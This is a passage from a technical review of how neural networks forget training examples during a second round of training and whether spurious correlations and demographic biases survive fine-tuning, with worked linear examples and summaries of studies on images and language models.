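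They then tested each kind on real images. For mislabelled examples, they gave 10% of the images in both halves a wrong label and tested how well each measurement identified them. They scored this by AUC, the probability that a measurement ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so guessing would score 0.5. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time scored 0.938 and learning time 0.740. The number of forgetting events scored only 0.580, perhaps because the network learns mislabelled images so late that it has little time left to forget them.

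| Dataset | Forgetting time | Learning time | Best measurement from the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.931 | 0.834 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.740 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.700 | 0.899 |
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.998 |

Maini and colleagues state that forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset, but their results show this only on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence in the given label during the first round does slightly better. The second round therefore adds little by itself for finding wrong labels, though combining learning and forgetting times gave the best or equal best score on each of these datasets. Forgetting time is more useful for distinguishing mislabeled examples from those that are difficult for other reasons.

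To test complex examples, the researchers mixed four MNIST digits with four kinds of CIFAR-10 photograph under four shared labels, again with 10% wrong labels. In the first round, the network learned many correctly labelled photographs as late as the mislabelled images. In the second, it forgot the mislabelled images much sooner than the correctly labelled ones, and forgetting times barely differed between correctly labelled photographs and digits.

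For rare examples, they used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five. They kept 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images of the five classes in each superclass, and trained the network to predict only the superclass. They averaged the results over 20 versions of the dataset, varying which classes had few images so that no class was always rare. Learning time was closely related to subgroup size, but forgetting time hardly depended on it.

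This is encouraging for small groups, but a random split puts half of each subgroup in B. Even the smallest subgroup had about 16 images there, and training on them could have prevented forgetting of the 16 or so in A. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a group that is absent from the second dataset.

Forgetting times were fairly stable across random seeds (correlation 0.81, against 0.52 for learning times) but less stable across architectures (0.63). They depended strongly on the learning rate in the second round. With a very low rate, the network could fit B without forgetting much of A, so forgetting times no longer distinguished between examples. A very high rate could make the network forget indiscriminately. Maini and colleagues recommend a rate similar to that of the first round, although they reduced it tenfold for CIFAR-100 in the label-noise test.

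### The overlap argument

Why would a network forget a mislabelled example before a rare one? Maini and colleagues answer this for a linear classifier with weights w and labels of +1 or −1. The margin of example i is mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which is positive when the answer is correct. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the second dataset's inputs to the weights. After t steps,

$$w(t) = w_A + \sum_{j \in B} \beta_j(t)\, y_j x_j, \qquad \beta_j(t) \ge 0,$$

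where w_A is the weight vector from the first round. The coefficient βⱼ grows fastest for examples that the classifier fits badly. Multiplying by yᵢxᵢ gives the margin of an old example:

$$m_i(t) = m_i(0) + \sum_{j \in B} \beta_j(t)\, y_i y_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

The product xᵢ·xⱼ is the overlap between an old input and a new one. New examples that share features and a label with the old one raise its margin. Those that share its features but have the other label lower the margin, and those with no features in common don't change it.

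A toy case with four input features shows the difference. The first marks a common group labelled +1, the second a common group labelled −1, and the third a rare group labelled +1. The fourth marks a detail found only in one image, which belongs to the common +1 group but is mislabelled −1. The smallest weights that give every old example a margin of at least 1 are w_A = (1, −1, 1, −2), where the −2 is the memorised correction for the mislabelled image. B contains one example of each common group, and β is the coefficient for the +1 example.

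| Old example | Input | Label | Margin at β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mislabelled | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Rare | (0, 0, 1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mislabelled image's margin is 1 − β, so once β exceeds 1, the classifier forgets it and gives the image its true label. The rare example doesn't overlap with either new example, so its margin stays at 1.

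Real inputs are noisy, so overlaps are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the new +1 example is (1, 0, −0.05, 0), which by chance slightly resembles the opposite of the rare group. The rare margin is then 1 − 0.05β, which reaches zero at β = 20. But β grows only with the logarithm of training time, because the loss shrinks as the fit improves. Under the exponential loss that Maini and colleagues use, with steps of size 0.1, β reaches 1 after about 45 steps and 20 after about 13 billion.

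With a chance overlap of +0.05, the classifier would never lose the rare example. As training on B continues, B's contribution grows without bound while that of the first round stays fixed, so in the limit only B matters. Because B contains no information about the rare group, the probability of error on a rare example tends to about one half, as Maini and colleagues prove. They also prove that, in high-dimensional data, there is very probably an intermediate time at which the classifier has forgotten the mislabelled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. In this theory, the classifier retains complex examples even after endless training, because B contains more examples from the same group with the same label.

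The proofs assume that different groups have no features in common and that the second dataset, B, has no rare or mislabelled examples. In a simulation that directly supports the explanation, Maini and colleagues took the mislabelled examples from rare groups instead of common ones, and the network forgot them about as slowly as the rare examples. A wrong label speeds up forgetting only if B contains similar examples with the right label.

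A similar formula holds for neural networks as long as the weights move only a little. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, used it to predict which old examples a language model would lose when they corrected one of its errors. For a model with a single output f, it says that training on a new example xⱼ changes the output for an old example xᵢ by

$$\Delta f(x_i) \approx \frac{K(x_i, x_j)}{K(x_j, x_j)}\,\Delta f(x_j),$$

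where K is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. K takes the place of the overlap between inputs, and people can't easily guess its value. In one case, Jin and Ren corrected a model's answer to a question about types of research used in evaluation. The model then wrongly decided that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. The correction had lowered the model's scores for "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the research question, where neither word was a likely answer. On the weight-loss question they fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, but that was enough to swap the two.

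Computing K for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Jin and Ren trained a second model to estimate it. This worked reasonably well for the language model BART but failed for T5. A less interpretable predictor, which used inner products of learned representations, did better.

### Isolated and conflicting minorities

One experiment by Maini and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that networks forget rare examples slowly. They trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and looked at the images it forgot first in the second round of training. These included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, which were correctly labelled but unusual. Maini and colleagues concluded that the network had been using the background as a spurious feature. Their evidence is a small set of pictures, and they don't report how often the network forgot each combination.

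The overlap argument can account for this. An aeroplane on grass shares its background with many horses, whereas the rare example in the toy case is isolated. Training on new pictures of horses on grass therefore affects the aeroplane picture partly as training on correctly labelled pictures affects a mislabelled one. So a small minority can be *isolated*, with features that few other examples share, or *conflicting*, with a spurious feature that it shares with a large group that has the other label.

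Most minority groups in the standard benchmarks are of the conflicting kind, meaning that they share a feature with many examples that have a different label. Waterbirds on land share their background with most landbirds, and blond men share their gender with non-blond men. The slow forgetting of isolated examples is therefore no reason to expect a network to retain these groups.

To see when the conflict wins, let c be the overlap due to the animal and s the overlap due to the background, and let a share α of the second dataset have the usual background. Every new example raises the margin of an old waterbird on land by c, since the bird's shape predicts the label in every group. The background lowers it by s for a share α of the new examples and raises it by s for the rest. If all new examples have equal weight, the average push is

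$$c - (2\alpha - 1)\,s .$$

The push is negative when the spurious feature is strong enough to come first, the same condition Fazla and Hashemi found for the first round. With c = 1, s = 1.5 and the 95% match of Waterbirds, the push is 1 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.35.

The equal weights are a serious simplification. New images of waterbirds on land start the second round with large losses, so their coefficients βⱼ grow faster than those of ordinary images. This could reverse the push for a while, but it stops helping once the network has memorised the new images, as it did the old ones.

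This difficulty disappears if training continues indefinitely. In the linear theory, the classifier eventually depends only on B, so it treats an old example exactly like one it has never seen. The share of a group that it forgets should then approach the test error, on that group, of a classifier trained on B alone. If real networks behaved like the linear model, a long second round on data like Waterbirds would erase over 40% of the old images of waterbirds on land and hardly any of landbirds on land, about the same rates at which Kumar's ERM network misclassified new images. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has measured it in this form.

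### What this implies for a rebalanced second round

Maini and colleagues split their data at random, so the second half had the same mix of groups as the first. They did not test fine-tuning on rebalanced data, so any conclusions about it from their results are also inferences.

In a group-balanced dataset, each background appears in half of the examples, so α = 0.5 and the background term is zero. The table shows the average push on an old example's margin, using equal weights and the same illustrative values, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

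| Old example | Random second split (95% match) | Group-balanced second split |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +2.35 | +1 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.35 | +1 |
| Landbird on water, mislabelled as waterbird | +0.35 | −1 |
| Member of an isolated group absent from the second split | 0 | 0 |

Balancing should therefore protect conflicting minorities, but it also means the background no longer helps the network classify majority examples. The network should still classify most of these correctly from the bird alone, but it could lose those in which the bird is small or hard to see and it had relied on the background. The small losses on the two large groups in Kumar's balanced network are consistent with this, although its training was restarted, so they can't show forgetting.

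Fine-tuning on balanced data could also make a network forget certain labelling errors that fine-tuning on a random second split would leave in place. For example, a landbird on water mislabelled "waterbird" fits the shortcut of predicting "waterbird" from a water background, so ordinary data support the wrong label but balanced data would not.

Balancing the known groups does not help an isolated minority. The second dataset needs examples from that minority, and someone has to know the minority exists to include them. Without those examples, the network would probably continue to classify the minority correctly for some time, then begin to misclassify some of its members by chance.

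*Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a second round of training on deliberately chosen data, though not on balanced groups. A language model trains first on a mixture that contains unsafe text, then on safe examples only. The proposed filter discards the first-round examples that the model forgets most, on the assumption that these are unsafe. The method depends on the choice of second dataset, because safe text contradicts the unsafe examples in particular. But the second round also made the model forget useful examples from the first.

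### Later tests

Few later papers have used second-split forgetting time. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a benchmark of ways to measure how hard an example is, left this measure out because it requires fine-tuning on a second dataset. Most later evidence comes from experiments in which the second round introduces new classes or a new task.

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten networks on half of the classes in CIFAR-100 and then on the other half. The networks first forgot the images they had learned last. How early the networks learned an image had a correlation of 0.995 with how many of them still classified it correctly at the end. This figure overstates how predictable forgetting is for any single image, because it was calculated from averages over groups of images. The order stayed the same when the networks also rehearsed a random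 sample of old images, equal to between 4% and 40% of the data.

This conflicts with Maini and colleagues' finding that networks learn complex examples late but don't forget them. The results probably differ because Maini and colleagues' second split contained every old class, so training on it kept supporting the complex examples. Hacohen and Tuytelaars' second dataset contained none of the old classes, so no old image had new examples of its class to support it. The network would first forget the images with the smallest margins, which are probably the ones it learned last. If this explanation is right, late learning predicts forgetting mainly when the second dataset leaves a group out.

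Other work has applied the overlap idea to whole groups. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) compares the gradient of each new example with the average gradient of an old group. For a small step with learning rate η, the group's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_g \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_g \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{new}} .$$

Training on a new example raises a group's loss if the example's gradient and the group's gradient point in opposite directions. If this happens for a group with poor results but not for one with good results, the gap between them widens. The formula doesn't include group size, so equal numbers in the first round shouldn't guarantee equal forgetting.

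A second round of training can reduce a language model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to recognise toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, with the same number of examples for each, and then trained it on general questions. In the most uneven case, accuracy on the toxicity task fell by 38 points on average and by 48 points for statements about Muslims. Accuracy also fell most for statements about Muslims after training on each of the two other question sets. However, the model's pretraining was not balanced and may have left some groups with weaker support from the start.

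Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, trained deepfake detectors on 11 datasets one after another, in order of release. They scored how unequal accuracy was across skin tones on a scale from 0 to 1. On the first dataset's test images, this score rose from 0.070 to 0.414 after ordinary fine-tuning on the other ten datasets. It ended at 0.062 when the detector instead trained at each stage on all the data collected so far.

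Das and colleagues also found that smaller groups are not always less protected. They used a method that limits changes to weights that were important for old data, and compared the weights important for each group with those important for the whole dataset. The closer the match, the better the method protects the group. Women with dark skin made up about 12% of the data but had a closer match than women with medium skin, who made up about 34%. Group size still matters for some methods, because a group's share of the data determined how many of its images a rehearsal memory held. Das and colleagues suggest that uneven forgetting also depends on how the network represents each group. They did not test this, but it fits the overlap argument.

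If overlap determines which old examples a model forgets, the model should also tend to forget examples with similar features together. Consistent with this, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) reports that a few simple patterns describe most of the links between what a language model learns and what it forgets. These patterns also help predict what the model will forget when it learns new tasks.

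### Hidden examples and erased examples

A network that gets an old example wrong after the second round may still retain some of what it learned about it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned language models on new facts and found that recall of old facts could collapse, recover while the models still trained only on new facts, and later decline for good. They argue that early training moves all the old representations in the same direction, which blocks recall but preserves the representations' positions relative to each other. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

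Second-split forgetting time partly accounts for such recoveries, because it is the epoch after which the network never gets the example right again. But it misses any recovery that would have happened if training had continued. It is an open question whether image classifiers recover minority examples in the same way. If they do, a short second round could make the damage to a minority group look worse than it is.

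Another way to look for traces of an old example, used in privacy research, is to test whether an attacker can tell that it was in the training data. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar et al., 2022) found that standard image, speech and language models became less vulnerable to such attacks on examples they had not been trained on recently, although in the worst case a model can memorise data for ever. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that examples a network now gets wrong can still carry a higher risk of exposure than typical ones. If this happened to a minority group, the network would misclassify its members while an attacker could still find out that they were in the training data.

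## When balanced data removes a spurious feature, and when it does not

Bias transfer in a second round of training depends partly on whether the spurious feature appears in the second dataset at all. A two-weight classifier is enough to show why.

### A classifier with two weights

Let the label y and the core feature x_c both be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the spurious feature x_s be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The classifier computes w_c x_c + w_s x_s and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive. Suppose the first round ended with w_c = 0.4 and w_s = 0.6. The output is then 1 for a waterbird on water, which is classified correctly, but −0.2 for a waterbird on land, which is misclassified.

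The second round lowers the squared error, ½(output − y)², in steps of size 0.1. For one example, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = (\text{output} - y)\,x_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_s} = (\text{output} - y)\,x_s .$$

If every bird in the second dataset is in front of a plain grey wall, x_s is always 0. The output for a waterbird is 0.4, so the error is −0.6. The core weight has a gradient of −0.6 and rises to 0.46. The spurious weight has a gradient of −0.6 × 0 = 0, so it stays at 0.6 however long training lasts.

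In a group-balanced dataset, half of the waterbirds are on water, with an error of 0, and half are on land, with an error of −1.2. The average gradient of the spurious weight is ½(0 × 1) + ½(−1.2 × −1) = 0.6, so the first step lowers this weight to 0.54. The core weight again rises to 0.46. Landbirds give the same gradients by symmetry.

The background may also still predict the label in the second dataset. If it matches the bird in a share m of the images, the spurious weight after t steps is

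$$w_s(t) = 0.6\,\bigl[1 - 0.2\,(1-m)\bigr]^t .$$

It shrinks by 10% per step in balanced data, by 1% per step when the match is 95%, as in Waterbirds, and not at all when the match is perfect. The table shows the classifier after 50 steps. In the last column, the bird is half hidden and gives half its usual signal.

| Background in the second dataset | Core weight | Spurious weight | Output for a waterbird on land | Same, bird half hidden |
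|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the second round) | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Absent | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Balanced | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Matches the bird in 95% of images | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.04 |

The classifier learns enough about birds from training on plain backgrounds to recognise a clearly visible waterbird on land. But swapping the land for water still raises its output by 1.2, as much as before, and it fails when the bird is hard to see. Testing only on clear pictures would therefore make it look as if the shortcut had gone.

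The same reasoning works with any number of features. As in the overlap argument, training a linear model only adds multiples of the new inputs to its weights, so it can't change them in a direction that is perpendicular to every input. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove the general result for logistic regression when the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, training ends at

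$$\hat w = w^{*} + P_{\perp}\, w_{\text{first}},$$

where w\* depends only on the second dataset and P⊥ w_first is the part of the first-round weights that is perpendicular to all its inputs. With plain backgrounds, these two parts are (1, 0) and (0, 0.6). With balanced backgrounds the second part is zero, so nothing from the first round remains once training has converged. For deep networks this is only a guide, because training the early layers on other features can also change how the network responds to a feature that it no longer sees.

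### A yellow square in ImageNet

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with a spurious feature they could control. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) on the dataset. They then fine-tuned it on other image collections, such as CIFAR-10, with no squares in the training images. To measure bias transfer, they added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong. They compared this number with the result for a network whose initial training images had no squares.

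When only the last layer was trained, the square caused more errors than in the comparison network across the target datasets. The effect was smaller but still present when all layers were trained, which may be partly specific to ResNet-18. When Salman and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with other standard architectures, the bias again transferred through frozen layers, but less of it transferred than in ResNet-18 when all layers were trained.

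The bias transferred even when few dogs had the square, and it showed no clear trend as their number rose. This fits the two-weight example poorly. Putting the square on more of the dogs made the first-round network more sensitive to it, so by that example more of the bias should have remained after the second round.

Salman and colleagues then balanced the feature by adding the square to the second dataset at random, equally often in every class. This removed the bias when they trained all layers, but some of it remained when they trained only the last layer.

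Retraining only the last layer can fail here because the frozen layers before it may already have mixed the core and spurious signals. In an extreme case, the last layer receives a single number, 0.4x_c + 0.6x_s, and can only rescale it. The best scaling factor on balanced data is 0.77, which gives a core weight of 0.31 and a spurious weight of 0.46. The spurious weight is still larger, so the classifier still gets waterbirds on land wrong. Real networks pass hundreds of features to the last layer, and retraining that layer can work well if the two signals are separate enough in those features.

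### Dogs, people and faces

Salman and colleagues also tested shortcuts that occur in ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on images of everyday scenes from MS-COCO, chosen so that people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned the network on a dataset with 485 cats, 485 dogs and no people. The presence of people in an image still strongly affected the network's accuracy, whether fine-tuning updated only the last layer or all layers.

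Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, could in principle erase an unused shortcut, but with the settings used here it would have shrunk an unused weight by less than 0.1% over the second round.

ImageNet also contains shortcuts that nobody planted. A network trained on it tends to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a round yellow shape, and "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues overlaid these patterns on test images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. The patterns heavily skewed the predictions of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet towards particular classes, again whether fine-tuning updated only the last layer or all layers. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this skew.

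In another experiment, the network was trained to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA. The first-round data contained 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, so the network learned to associate men with "old" and women with "young". One of the second-round datasets contained 5,000 young women and 5,000 old women. Fine-tuning on it did not remove the association, whichever layers were trained.

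Gender still has a value in this dataset, and it is the same for every face. Suppose the two-weight classifier now judges age, with positive outputs meaning "old" and x_s equal to +1 for men and −1 for women. It also has an intercept b, a constant added to every output, which starts at 0. Women's outputs are shifted by b − w_s, which starts at −0.6. Training removes this shift by moving b up to 0.3 and w_s down to 0.3. But men's outputs are shifted by b + w_s, which remains 0.6, so the classifier still leans towards "old" for men.

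Adding men to the second dataset did not solve the problem. The main text of the paper describes the plotted result as using equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix, the plot used 80% women and 20% men. The appendix also reports results for an equal split, with 2,500 faces in each of the four groups. Even with that split and all layers trained, the network was more sensitive to gender than one whose first round of training used balanced data.

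| Spurious feature | In the second dataset | Last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | absent | bias remained | bias remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square | balanced across classes | some bias remained | bias removed |
| People next to dogs | absent | bias remained | bias remained |
| Fence and tennis-ball patterns | absent | bias remained | bias remained |
| Gender, for judging age | women only | bias remained | bias remained |
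| Gender, for judging age | equal numbers in all four groups | bias remained | bias remained |

The last row contradicts the rule that balance removes a shortcut once all layers can change. One possible reason is that the second round had only about 200 steps (20 epochs of 10,000 images in batches of 1,024). Another is that the network memorised the young men and old women, as can happen in the first round, which would leave no errors to push it away from relying on gender. Salman and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

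### What the second dataset can correct

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained all layers of a ResNet-50 in every experiment. They trained one network to tell men from women in CelebA, as a deliberately biased starting point, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces, for comparison. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men, where a false positive is a face that the network wrongly labels as having the attribute.

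For 7 of the 11 attributes, starting from the gender network produced no larger gap than starting from the most biased comparison network. The exceptions were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. The second datasets kept the natural link between gender and each attribute, so this experiment measures how much bias the first round of training adds to the bias learned from the second dataset.

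Wang and Russakovsky found that the first round added more bias when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the second dataset, and when the attribute was less salient, meaning harder to learn than gender. Both effects were statistically significant, but they come from only 22 observations on 11 attributes, and the confidence intervals are wide. We would expect both effects from the two-weight example, because a strong correlation slows the decline of the spurious weight, and a faint core feature leaves that weight more influence over the answer.

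The number of images also mattered. For earrings, the gender network and the comparison network had similar gaps after about 512 images. For eyebags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took about 4,096. Networks trained from scratch avoided the biased starting point and had smaller gaps, but they were much less accurate on small datasets.

More fine-tuning data did not always help. In one test on COCO, Wang and Russakovsky selected images in which the objects were strongly associated with gender. Increasing the fine-tuning dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between models with biased and unbiased starting points. They attribute this to the correlation being strong enough for the network to keep benefiting from it.

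They then tried to correct the bias by changing the second dataset. They started from MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, and fine-tuned it to recognise eyebags. In the test set, women made up 20% of the faces with eyebags. The researchers raised women's share of these faces in the training data by replacing images while keeping the total at 1,024, or by reweighting existing images. The table also gives the AUC for distinguishing faces with and without eyebags.

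| Women among training faces with eyebags | Gap, replaced images | AUC | Gap, reweighted images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.892 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.886 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.86 |

Moving from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the gap with no visible drop in AUC. Moving to 40% removed most of the rest but lowered AUC slightly. Reweighting reduced the gap less, presumably because it adds no new examples of the rare combination.

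These figures reflect more than bias transfer, because the original gap of −0.46 came partly from the second dataset itself, in which eyebags were strongly linked to men. The correction weakened that link. The experiment shows that a fairly small change to the second dataset can outweigh everything else that contributes to the gap. It doesn't show that the network stopped using gender, because two opposing influences of gender could produce a gap near zero.

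### Kinds of object that the first round left out

The first round of training can also harm a minority by leaving it out. For example, a network trained only on images of pump bottles of soap may not recognise a bar of soap. Wang and Russakovsky simulated this with 12 pairs of face attributes, treating each pair as two varieties of one class. They compared a network whose first round left out one variety with a network whose first round included it. After fine-tuning on 128 images with equal numbers of both varieties, the network that had missed the variety in its first round had an AUC 0.124 lower on that variety. With 1,024 images, its AUC was 0.036 lower.

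In a harder version, the missing variety made up only 10% of the positive examples in the second dataset. With 128 images, raising this share to 30% closed the deficit for 6 of the 12 pairs, and with 1,024 images it did so for 8.

Another experiment used household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world with very different incomes. The networks were fine-tuned on 128 images, 90% from COCO, which mostly shows richer countries, and 10% from Dollar Street. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy on Dollar Street, while one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse collection, reached 13.1%. Raising Dollar Street's share to 20%, or about 13 more photographs, increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%, a larger gain than pretraining on GeoDE gave.

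The absolute figures are puzzlingly low. An answer counted as correct if the object was among the network's top five guesses, and five random guesses among the 15 test objects would be right a third of the time. Either the network was choosing among more labels than these 15, or it did worse than chance. The comparison is also uneven, because only the ImageNet network was given the extra photographs, and the GeoDE network would probably have improved with them too.

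### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. This explains the result for the balanced yellow square, where training all layers removed the bias, but it can't explain the results for people and dogs or for age and gender, where the bias remained even when all layers were trained.

A better explanation is whether the spurious feature was absent from the second dataset or balanced in it. People, fences and tennis balls were missing from Salman and colleagues' second datasets, so those datasets provided little training signal to change how the network responded to them. Wang and Russakovsky's second datasets always included both men and women, and changing their proportions provided direct evidence against the shortcut.

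Dataset size alone does not explain the difference. In Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, the gap for eyebags stopped depending on the starting point at about 4,096 images, but Salman and colleagues still found bias after fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images of faces. What the network had learned in the first round may matter more. Salman and colleagues' network had learned to use gender to judge age, and it was trained on the same task in the second round. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender but had not yet linked it to eyebags or earrings.

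The papers also differ in their criteria. Salman and colleagues count any bias beyond that of a network with an unbiased first round of training as bias transfer. Wang and Russakovsky ask whether a practitioner can make the gap small while keeping the network accurate. An accurate network with a small gap could therefore still show bias transfer as Salman and colleagues define it.

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) independently tested balanced data in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, with mixed results. They fine-tuned whole networks on one task after another. In the first task, half of the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in grey. The second task had new classes with equal numbers of colour and grey images. After the second task, adding or removing colour changed more of a network's correct answers if its first task had been biased. They also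 used CelebA with the same combination of age and gender as Salman and colleagues, but there ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data left no visible difference between networks with biased and unbiased first rounds.

A shortcut sometimes survives even when the feature is balanced and all layers are trained, and two studies of the same shortcut disagree. Lee and colleagues' other tests suggest that it matters how much the network is allowed to change in the second round of training. Methods designed to stop a network from forgetting its first task also preserved more of its bias. In a sequence of ten tasks, the colour bias from the first could survive training on nine unbiased ones, especially with methods that strongly protected old knowledge.

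### CLIP and other large vision models

Large pretrained models have seen far more varied data than the networks in these experiments, so a feature's absence from the fine-tuning data can be harmless. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, to recognise blond hair using only 64 images, all of women. Half were photographs from CelebA, and the other half were copies with the hair edited to the opposite colour. The resulting model had high accuracy and high worst-group accuracy on CelebA's test images, which include men.

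The theorem allows for both this result and the one for age and gender, where fine-tuning on women alone left the bias in place, although the two seem to conflict. A model tends to keep what it learned in the first round of training about a feature that doesn't vary in the second dataset, but CLIP had not been trained on the particular link between gender and blond hair in CelebA. Editing the hair also balanced age, hairstyle and every other attribute. In a further test, editing worked better than balancing the number of images per group.

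A broad first round of training does not protect a model if the second dataset contains the shortcut. The same CLIP model, fine-tuned on all of CelebA, was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. Zhang and Zhou (2024) argue in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency* that a second round can introduce bias even after a first round with a fairness constraint, and even if the second round trains only the last layer. Their evidence is a plot of how a small network represented men and women in income data, which is suggestive at best.

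How much a large model keeps also varies with the model and the fine-tuning dataset. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, measured how similarly six models represented pictures of objects with men and with women. They calculated the rank correlation between these similarities before and after fine-tuning. For CLIP, it was 0.87 after fine-tuning on COCO and 0.65 after fine-tuning on the larger Open Images collection. For ResNet-18, it was 0.07 and 0.34, respectively. The correlations were calculated from a small number of categories, and a stable ranking does not necessarily mean that the model's answers are biased.

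Later work has mostly confirmed that large models carry over spurious features from pretraining. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that the frozen features of models such as CLIP contain correlations from their web data. On a set of face images, the paper's repair method worked better as the number of examples that contradicted the shortcut grew. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that ImageNet pretraining passes on some reliance on an object's position in the image, but that the fine-tuned models had slightly less of this bias than models trained from scratch.

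In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) give a recent example of a feature that stays correlated with the label. They studied one attention head in a pretrained vision transformer. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, the head focused more on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, than on the lungs. After 15 epochs of training all layers, it still did so in 121 of the 123. They explain that the printed text was correlated with disease in the training data, so nothing in training discouraged the behaviour.

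It is less certain that the text influenced any diagnosis. Switching off this component in a classifier that others had already fine-tuned on X-rays changed only 5% of the answers, and the share was no higher for images where the component had focused on the corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with the text having little effect on the answers.

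*SWiFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole network on data balanced by reweighting gave inconsistent results when the network had already learned a strong shortcut. Retraining only the last layer generally gave better accuracy and less bias, the reverse of what happened with the yellow square. This is further evidence that training every layer doesn't guarantee the shortcut will be removed.

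### Language models

Fine-tuning data for language models is rarely designed to contradict a particular shortcut, so most of the evidence concerns features that are absent from the data or still correlated with the answer. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced odd behaviour in the open model Tülu 3 to accidental patterns in its fine-tuning examples, such as a style of question that usually came with one type of answer. These patterns persisted through later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues that ordinary fine-tuning can't remove social biases from pretraining, because a correction computed for the original Llama and Mistral models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. This shows that much of the bias remained, but instruction tuning wasn't designed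 to remove it.

Prompting adapts a model without changing its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured gender bias on a task where the model works out whom a pronoun refers to, and found correlations of at least 0.94 between a model's bias before and after prompting.

Fine-tuning data that does address the bias can have a large effect. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found that altering a language model before fine-tuning did little to reduce bias in the resulting classifiers, but even slight changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's results for images.

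A classifier's error rates can fall while it relies on a shortcut almost as much as before. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), Llama models read clinical notes to identify drug use. Without fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version wrongly inferred drug use in 61% of notes about smokers and 30% of notes about non-smokers. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version did so in 36% and 7%. Both rates were much lower, but the difference between them only fell from 31 points to 29. For alcohol, the difference fell from 37 points to 20. The two versions differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it suggests that fine-tuning made the model less likely to report drug use in general while barely reducing the influence of smoking.

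## How far the weights must move

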